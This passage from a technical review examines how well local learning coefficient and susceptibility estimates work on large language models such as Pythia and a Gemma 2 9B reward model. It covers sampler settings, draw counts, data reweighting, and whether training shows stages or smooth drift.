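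In Ji and colleagues' plain SGLD runs, the chains drifted far from the one-billion-parameter model's original predictions. The runs covered the full model and five of its components at four checkpoints each, with standard settings of γ = 100, nβ = 636 (n/log n for their data) and 160 steps. With a step size of 0.00001, most estimates were negative, with a median of −172, because the gradient had in effect trained the model further on the bracket task. With a step size of 0.0001, the chains for the full model and the feed-forward layer diverged. A γ of about 700,000 would have kept the weights close to their trained values, but the loss would then have had almost no influence on the draws.

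The bracket task is a hard case because Pythia was never trained specifically on it and its loss there could still fall a lot. Estimates on ordinary text may not fail in the same way. But the result shows that the rule of thumb is about computing capacity and is a poor guide to whether the sampling works.

### Are a few hundred draws enough?

Timaeus's second claim is that the number of draws needed grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. It calls this "a remarkable empirical fact" but gives no measurements of how the number of draws changes with model size.

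The quadratic formula suggests why a larger model might need fewer draws for the same relative precision, since random errors in different directions largely cancel. Each direction has a share s between 0 and 1 and contributes s/2 to the estimate. For a single independent draw, nβ times the rise in loss has mean ½·Σs, which is λ̂, and variance ½·Σs², which is at most λ̂. The relative standard deviation is therefore at most 1/√λ̂. For λ̂ = 300, this bound is 5.8% for one draw and 1.4% for the average of 16 independent draws. For λ̂ = 30,000, it is about 0.6% for one draw.

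Small changes between checkpoints are harder to measure. At λ̂ = 300, a single draw has a standard deviation of up to 17, so getting the error down to 1 could take 300 independent draws.

All of this applies to independent draws from a chain that has settled, but successive steps of a chain are far from independent. The chains for the largest Pythia run for 100 steps, while under the plain SGLD update they would need about 1,100 to spread out along a gently curved direction. Running more chains of the same length would reduce the estimate's variance but not its bias.

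This happened in Ji and colleagues' component runs. They saved the last 60 draws of each chain, after 100 steps of burn-in, and compared the first half of those draws with the second. On the task with four bracket types, the average loss was still rising in 90.5% of 20,654 runs. Averaging only the saved draws instead of every step raised the typical estimate by 89%. Yet the two ways of averaging ranked the components almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.994. So a few hundred correlated draws gave a stable ranking in this case, but the values depended on when the chain stopped.

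The published numbers of draws don't settle the question either, because they partly reflect how much compute researchers had. Urdshals and colleagues ran shorter chains on their largest models than on their smallest. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* lists 200 draws for a network with 432,989 parameters. It rejects settings if successive losses are strongly correlated or if independent chains level off at different values, but slow chains can pass the second check before they have settled.

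A stricter test compares the variation between chains with the variation within each one and estimates how many independent draws the chains are equivalent to. Ji and colleagues required at least 400. With four chains of 512 to 1,024 saved draws, all 144 components passed on synthetic and natural text. But these runs used a high temperature, at which the target distribution was still close to the Gaussian noise the chains started from.

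Sampling was much harder at lower temperatures. Another experiment sampled seven components at six checkpoints over a range of temperatures and distances, with exact gradients and 4,096 saved draws per target. Each comparison paired the true loss with its quadratic approximation, and both passed in only 405 of 630 pairs. Most failures came at the lowest temperatures, where steep directions force small steps, so the remaining directions change slowly. The number of draws needed evidently depends on temperature as well as model size, and the low temperatures are the ones that matter for the LLC.

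Extending the four chains at one checkpoint of the largest Pythia from 100 to 5,000 steps and plotting λ̂ against chain length would show how far the published estimates are from settling. This would take about 175 GPU-hours, a third of the compute needed for a single pass over all the checkpoints.

### Susceptibilities

The same draws can also be used to estimate susceptibilities, the measures of how a model responds to small changes in its data. For a quantity φ, such as the loss on a benchmark, and a training example z, the susceptibility is

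χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L)

where ℓ_z is the loss on z, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the draws. Giving z more weight makes draws with an unusually high loss on z less likely. If φ also tends to be high on those draws, its average falls.

Suppose there are two equally likely draws. On the first, ℓ_z − L is 0.1 above its mean and the benchmark loss is 0.2 above its mean. On the second, both are below their means by the same amounts. The covariance is 0.02, so χ = −0.02, and adding weight to z should lower the benchmark loss.

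φ can also describe part of a model. *Patterning* (2026) uses the rise in loss when only one attention head's parameters vary. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computes susceptibilities of this kind for every attention head on 780,000 pairs of a context and its next token, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. Measurements multiply quickly here, because every example needs its own covariance with every head.

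*Patterning* reverses the calculation, working out how to reweight the data to produce a desired change in the model. It tested this on small transformers, and the first large application came in September 2026.

### A reward model with nine billion parameters

In *Patterning in Practice*, George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet used the method on a reward model built from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Developers use a reward model's scores to train language models. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. That answer tends to be the longer of the two, so reward models often learn to prefer long or heavily formatted answers.

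The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias. In its Easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the wrong one. In the Hard comparisons, the wrong one is, and in the Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style.

1. Train the reward model on 74,508 pairs.
2. Sample parameters around the result, and record the losses on the training pairs and on the three parts of RM-Bench.
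3. Compute the susceptibility of each part's loss to each training pair.
4. Choose a target, here a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard, and solve for the smallest reweighting of the pairs that should produce it.
5. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in these pairs. They also tried a finer target that treats five subject areas separately, which makes 15 losses instead of three. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

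| Test | Original | Three losses | Fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The original model did worse than chance on the Hard comparisons. Reweighting raised its accuracy there by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), while overall accuracy barely changed. SteerRM, a competing method, suppresses formatting features inside the model without retraining. Its best result is a gain of 13.2 points on a different reward model.

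A serious side effect was that accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy comparisons for prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. Resetting the weights of those pairs to 1 removed about two thirds of the drop, and the target with fifteen losses largely avoided the problem.

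The draws evidently contain useful information about the data, since reweighting the pairs by length alone did far worse. It overshot so much that accuracy on Hard ended up above accuracy on Easy. But the success of reweighting by susceptibility doesn't validate the absolute values of LLC estimates, which depend on the average rise in loss over the draws, while a susceptibility depends on how two losses vary together. Nothing in an LLC estimate corrects an error of scale, whereas the strength of the reweighting was chosen by trying several values. If every susceptibility had been too small by a factor of 100, a different strength would have given the same weights.

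The sampler settings would also be poor for estimating λ. With nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, the soft threshold on curvature, γ/nβ, is about 167. On the invented landscape from the earlier comparison of settings, where the true λ is 13,650, even a perfect sampler would give an estimate of 39. When γ is this large, the susceptibility is roughly the dot product of two gradients divided by γ. Reweighting the pairs by that dot product would show whether the chains add anything beyond it.

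The evaluation is weakened because the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings. The reweighting was too large for the theory of small changes to apply, so they treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the change and the benefit at this strength as an empirical finding.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, the generation after the H200. Sampling probably took little of that time. The chains ran for 12,000 steps in total on batches of 16 pairs, so they processed 192,000 pairs. Recording the loss of every training pair at each of the 400 saved draws requires about 30 million evaluations. Even if sampling takes three times as much computation per pair as evaluation, the recording would take about 50 times as much computation as the sampling.

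### The largest models so far

The largest model with a whole-model LLC estimate has 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest with susceptibility estimates has nine billion. In November 2026, Ji and colleagues also named these two models as the largest to which these methods had been applied.

Timaeus planned to reach tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. Judging by the published record, neither Timaeus nor anyone else has done so, though unpublished runs may have gone further. *Patterning in Practice* trained Gemma 2 27B but did not sample it. The training pairs were weighted with the 9B model's susceptibilities, and the 27B model's accuracy on Hard rose by 13.6 points. The same weights raised accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

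With the token budget used for Pythia, one estimate for a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 14 GPU-hours and 430 GB of memory to hold four copies of the model. These requirements don't explain why sampling stopped at nine billion parameters. Finding settings that work would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, because the search covers 36 settings at each of three checkpoints, and few developers release the checkpoints it needs.

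## Do the estimates show plateaus and transitions at scale, or smooth drift?

The published estimates for large models show a smooth rise. Urdshals and colleagues plotted λ̂ against training step for the Pythia models and found that it rises smoothly in every model with at least 160 million parameters. But their curves start at step 2,000, after the best-documented transition in Pythia's training.

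### The Pythia curves

| Parameters | λ̂ from step 2,000 to step 90,000 | Sampler step size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Not a smooth rise, and very large at step 90,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 31 million | Not a smooth rise | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 70 million | Not a smooth rise | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 160 million | Smooth rise | 10⁻⁴ |
| 410 million | Smooth rise | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 billion | Smooth rise | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.4 billion | Smooth rise | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
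| 2.8 billion | Smooth rise | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6.9 billion | Smooth rise | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Urdshals and colleagues were studying compression, so they did not divide these curves into stages. For small transformers, Hoogland and colleagues placed a stage boundary where the slope of λ̂ against log time is zero or reaches a low minimum. In a steady rise the slope is never zero, so a boundary is possible only where the slope falls and then rises again. If λ̂ grows in proportion to log t, √t or t, this never happens, and the whole window counts as one stage.

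A curve described as "smooth" could still include a pause. Steps 2,000 to 10,000 make up 42% of the window in log time but only 9% on a linear axis, where a slowdown would be easy to miss. Applying the rule to the estimates themselves would show whether there was one.

The larger models clearly show no drops in λ̂ like those in the small regression transformer, where it fell by 12 and then by 44. A dip as small as the two-layer language model's 1.57 would be much harder to see, because error in the baseline loss alone can shift a Pythia estimate by about 1. Using the same batches at every checkpoint would cancel some of that error.

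We can't tell from the table whether small Pythia models have stages that large ones lack, because the three models with irregular curves are also the three that Urdshals and colleagues sampled with the largest step sizes. Rerunning the 70-million-parameter model with a step size of 10⁻⁴, and the 160-million-parameter model with 3 × 10⁻⁴, would help to separate the effect of model size from that of the sampler.

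Some of the irregularity is probably real, because the main quantization method, which doesn't involve the sampler, failed at step 90,000 on the models with 14 and 70 million parameters. Even so, an irregular curve doesn't necessarily show distinct stages. The stages in the two-layer language model were convincing because they recurred in five training runs and other measurements changed at the same time. Nobody has published either check for the small Pythia curves.

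### The claim of phase changes at seven billion parameters

Public claims go beyond what these curves show. In the podcast episode *Embryology of AI*, The Cognitive Revolution interviewed Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, the founders of Timaeus. According to the episode description, they have shown that the LLC can reveal "critical phase changes" during the training of models with up to seven billion parameters. The host, Nathan Labenz, adds in his introduction that these changes correspond to the appearance of important circuits. Neither the description nor the introduction gives a measurement or names a paper.

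The guests claim less. Murfet says they see clear transitions in small systems, but "nobody really expects to see hundreds of very clear ..." in large ones. He describes training at that scale as fairly homogeneous on the surface, so finding structure in it requires a closer look. He says Timaeus has been studying models with up to seven billion parameters. Hoogland says they have validated their methods for finding circuits in models with three million parameters, and that the methods will quite likely work at seven billion by the end of the year.

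Hoogland, Murfet and their co-authors published one of the smooth curves, for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Timaeus may have unpublished results that support the stronger claim. Or the description may have combined two true statements, that Timaeus found transitions in small models and that it has studied models with seven billion parameters.

### What happens before step 2,000

Induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, form early in Pythia's training. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) measured when this happens in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* by giving each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed it in the first copy. Because the tokens were random, the model could not have memorized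 the sequence. They also measured how well attention links each word to the word it depends on grammatically.

The transition is dated to the first checkpoint at which a score exceeds a threshold. For Pythia, this is step 1,000, at about 2 billion tokens. The preceding checkpoint is step 512, so the scores cross the threshold somewhere between the two. The first LLC estimate comes after this crossing, at 4.2 billion tokens.

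The other stages of the two-layer language model are harder to place. It had finished learning induction after about 1.7 billion tokens, so if timing depends on the number of tokens, all four stages with known content would end before Pythia's first LLC estimate. If timing depends on the number of training steps, the dip in λ̂ and the stage after it would run from step 6,500 to step 17,000, well inside the window. Aoyama and Wilcox found that both matter, because changing the batch size of the small GPT-2 models they trained moved the transition. In the GPT-2 models they used to test individual heads, it came at around 64 million tokens. Neither conversion is therefore reliable, but induction heads don't need one because they have been measured directly in Pythia.

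A measure of the models' behavior, how well their word probabilities predict the time people take to read each word, peaks at about the same time. Earlier research that Aoyama and Wilcox build on found that these predictions improve until about 2 billion tokens in every Pythia size and then get worse, even though the loss keeps falling. This result matters for the larger models because Aoyama and Wilcox tested individual heads in Pythia models with only 70 to 410 million parameters. In three of their four collections of reading times, the predictions were best near the transition in attention. They also found that suppressing the specialized heads during training reduced the later decline, which suggests that the link is causal.

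Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, report an even earlier change. They ran 96 long documents through 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. For each document at each layer, they measured how far the document's average token vector lies from that of the other documents, relative to the variation within the document, and the effective number of directions in which its token vectors vary. In eight fully trained models from five families, the deeper layers all fall in the same small region of the plane defined by these two measurements. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of deep-layer states inside this region jumps from almost zero to a large majority between steps 256 and 512.

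Counting states inside a boundary can exaggerate a jump. If the states form a bell-shaped cloud that drifts steadily across the boundary, the share inside goes from 2% to 98% while the cloud moves only four standard deviations. The inertia coefficient, which measures how much of one layer's movement carries over into the next, is a better sign of a transition, and it drops to nearly zero in the same interval. Song and colleagues also measured how quickly nearby paths converge from layer to layer, and this rate becomes positive without a jump. Some statistics therefore show a transition and others don't, even for one model over one training run.

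Steps 256 and 512 are neighboring checkpoints, about 540 million tokens apart, so a change that looks instantaneous in these data could have happened gradually over the whole interval.

### Could the early checkpoints show a plateau?

EleutherAI released 12 checkpoints from before step 2,000, counting the untrained network. Estimating λ at all of them would take 42 GPU-hours for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, at 3.5 GPU-hours per checkpoint, and about 9 for Pythia-1.4B if time grows in proportion to model size. Choosing sampler settings is harder, because settings that work late in training can make chains diverge on early checkpoints. Early checkpoints are also further from any minimum of the loss, which makes negative estimates more likely.

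If λ̂ rose sharply as induction heads formed, these checkpoints would probably show the rise, but they might not show a plateau before it. From step 1 to step 512, the step number doubles between checkpoints, a gap of 0.69 in natural-log time. The dip in the two-layer language model lasted only 0.27, so a dip that short could fall between two checkpoints. Showing that λ̂ levels off and rises again requires several estimates on each side of the pause, but the release has only two checkpoints for the transition in attention, at steps 512 and 1,000.

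Coverage is much better later in training. The release contains 89 checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, and by step 10,000 neighboring ones are only 0.1 apart in log time. Researchers who used every checkpoint would not miss a long plateau in that range. Urdshals and colleagues report no estimates beyond step 90,000.

### Pythia-1B from beginning to end

Ji and colleagues provide the only detailed record of the loss landscape at all 154 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. Their SGLD curve for the whole model so closely resembles an inverted loss curve that its early part isn't independent evidence of stages. Their measurements of individual components are more useful.

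The quantity A, half the sum of a component's curvatures, falls by a median factor of 9.4 and then rises again late in training. The ratio of the quartic coefficient B to A peaks between steps 128 and 512 and then declines.

The position of that peak depends on the units, so its overlap with the interval in which Song and colleagues saw their jump may not mean that both are signs of the same transition. In their main results, Ji and colleagues measured each displacement relative to the size of the final weights, so that a given displacement is the same change in the weights at every checkpoint. For seven components, they also measured displacements relative to the size of the weights at that checkpoint. The table compares the two measures for the feed-forward part of the model's third layer.

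| Step | A, final weights as unit | A, current weights as unit | B/A, final weights as unit | B/A, current weights as unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 0.13 | −5.0 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.40 | 0.08 | 12.9 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 8,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 32,000 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 143,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Within the window that Urdshals and colleagues sampled, curvature has a turning point around step 8,000 if the final weights are the unit, but rises throughout if the current weights are. B/A has one clear peak with the final weights as the unit and goes up and down with the current weights. Five of the seven components end with less curvature than they started with when the final weights are the unit, and six end with more when the current weights are.

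Turning points are the stage boundaries that depend least on the tolerance in the plateau rule. However, rescaling the weights can change an estimate of λ at finite temperature, even though it does not change the true λ. Before treating a turning point in λ̂ as a stage boundary, researchers would need to check that it still appears after rescaling.

A turning point in one component's curve can also come from changes elsewhere in the model. Ji and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints to find the source of the late rise in curvature. Changes in earlier layers accounted for a median of 108% of the rise, while changes in the component's own weights lowered the curvature (−23%). An attention head's curve could therefore turn upward because its input changed, even if the head was developing no new function.

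### Does the estimate follow a feature as it forms?

Ji and colleagues' linear readout of the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket improves from R² = 0.034 to 0.684 over training. The components' λ̂ also rises over this period, but its changes from one checkpoint to the next are barely correlated with the readout's, with a median correlation of 0.05, or 0.02 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step.

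The result looks damaging for a method meant to show when features form. The other measurements do no better, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.06 for two versions of the Fisher trace, −0.03 for the size of the gradient, −0.12 for the loss and 0.00 for the effect of removing the component. If the readout's rise were spread evenly over the run, R² would change by only 0.004 between checkpoints, which could easily be less than the error in measuring it. The near-zero correlation may therefore be due as much to noise in the measured changes in R² as to a weak estimator.

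The correlation is also a poor test for an early transition, because it gives equal weight to all 153 intervals between checkpoints, and 141 of them come after step 2,000. It would hardly change if λ̂ followed the feature perfectly in the first 12 intervals and not at all afterwards.

### How sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve

Labenz suggests in the interview that a large model may go through many small transitions that can't be seen in their sum. A calculation shows how many this would take. Suppose λ̂ rises by 300 between steps 2,000 and 90,000, entirely through sudden jumps of equal size at random points in log time. The window can be divided into 40 intervals, with the step number growing by 10% in each.

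| Number of jumps | Size of each | Average rise per interval | Typical deviation from the average | Intervals without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 7.5 | 15 | 78% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | Practically none |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 0.5 | None |

Ten jumps would produce an obvious staircase, and a hundred would produce an uneven curve with about three flat intervals. With a thousand, the curve would look smooth even though the whole rise came from jumps, because the unevenness would be about as large as the error from the baseline loss. If that error is 1 for each estimate and independent between checkpoints, it adds about 1.4 to the deviation in every interval.

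Jumps in opposite directions would be even harder to detect in the total λ̂. If one group of heads adds 3 to λ̂ while another subtracts 3, the total does not change. Hoogland distinguishes between transitions where a model becomes more complex as it learns more and transitions where it finds a simpler solution at about the same loss.

The calculation assumes that the jumps happen independently. If hundreds of small jumps happened together, they would appear as one large step. The formation of induction heads may be such an event, since specialized heads appear within a short period and in-context learning improves soon afterwards. Summing might therefore explain why small changes are not visible after step 2,000, but it would be a poor explanation if λ̂ also rose smoothly through the first thousand steps.

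### Three explanations and how to test them

The smooth curves after step 2,000 have three main explanations. Large models may develop without stages, summing over the whole model may hide the stages, or the estimator may miss them. Researchers could take measurements to distinguish these explanations, because each predicts different results.

| Explanation | λ̂ for single heads and layers | λ̂ for the whole model with a lower curvature threshold and longer chains |
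|---|---|---|
| No stages | Smooth | Smooth |
| Hidden by summing | Steps at different times | Still smooth |
| Missed by the estimator | Smooth at the usual settings | Plateaus and jumps appear |

The first explanation is the simplest, and none of the λ̂ curves for the larger models contradicts it. One documented change falls inside the window. Biderman and colleagues reported that after step 65,000, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training data. Yet λ̂ rises smoothly in both sampled models in this size range. This is weak evidence either way, because the improvement may have been gradual and may not have changed how many parameters the data constrain.

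In Pythia-1B, the curves of individual components are surprisingly similar. The median rank correlation between two components' curves over training is 0.91 for A and 0.93 for B. It is only 0.47 for the effects of removing the components, so their importance follows much more varied paths than their geometry does. The components' curves evidently share a common trend, which suggests that summing is not the main reason the whole model's curve is smooth. But a rank correlation over the whole run mostly reflects the long-term trend, and each component could still have small steps on top of it.

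If 1,000 jumps of 0.3 were spread evenly over 144 components, each component would have about seven jumps, and its λ̂ would rise by about 2 in total. Detecting such steps would require a sampling error well below 0.3 for each component. Wang and colleagues' curves for the two-layer language model show that such estimates can distinguish attention heads with different functions, but nobody has published such curves for a large Pythia on ordinary text.

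The estimator could miss a real transition if the newly constrained directions had little curvature. Suppose a new circuit constrains 1,000 directions with a curvature of 0.1 each, which raises the true λ by 500. At the Pythia settings, where the soft threshold is 10, the quadratic formula gives a rise of only 5, even if the chain has settled. If λ̂ is 300, a 2% change in the contribution of all the other directions would be larger than that rise. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would raise the circuit's contribution to 250 and make the transition easy to detect.

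A threshold of this kind does not necessarily prevent the estimates from showing stages. Hoogland and colleagues found their stages in the two-layer language model at a threshold of 4.6, not far below 10, but their chains came much closer to settling than those for the largest Pythia.

Researchers could therefore use the two-layer model as a control that takes little compute. They could sample it again with γ = 300, nβ = 30 and chains that stop equally early, keeping only checkpoints spaced like Pythia's. If its pauses and dip disappeared, the smooth Pythia curves would be weak evidence about whether large models develop in stages. If the pauses and dip remained, the estimator would be a less likely reason for the smoothness.
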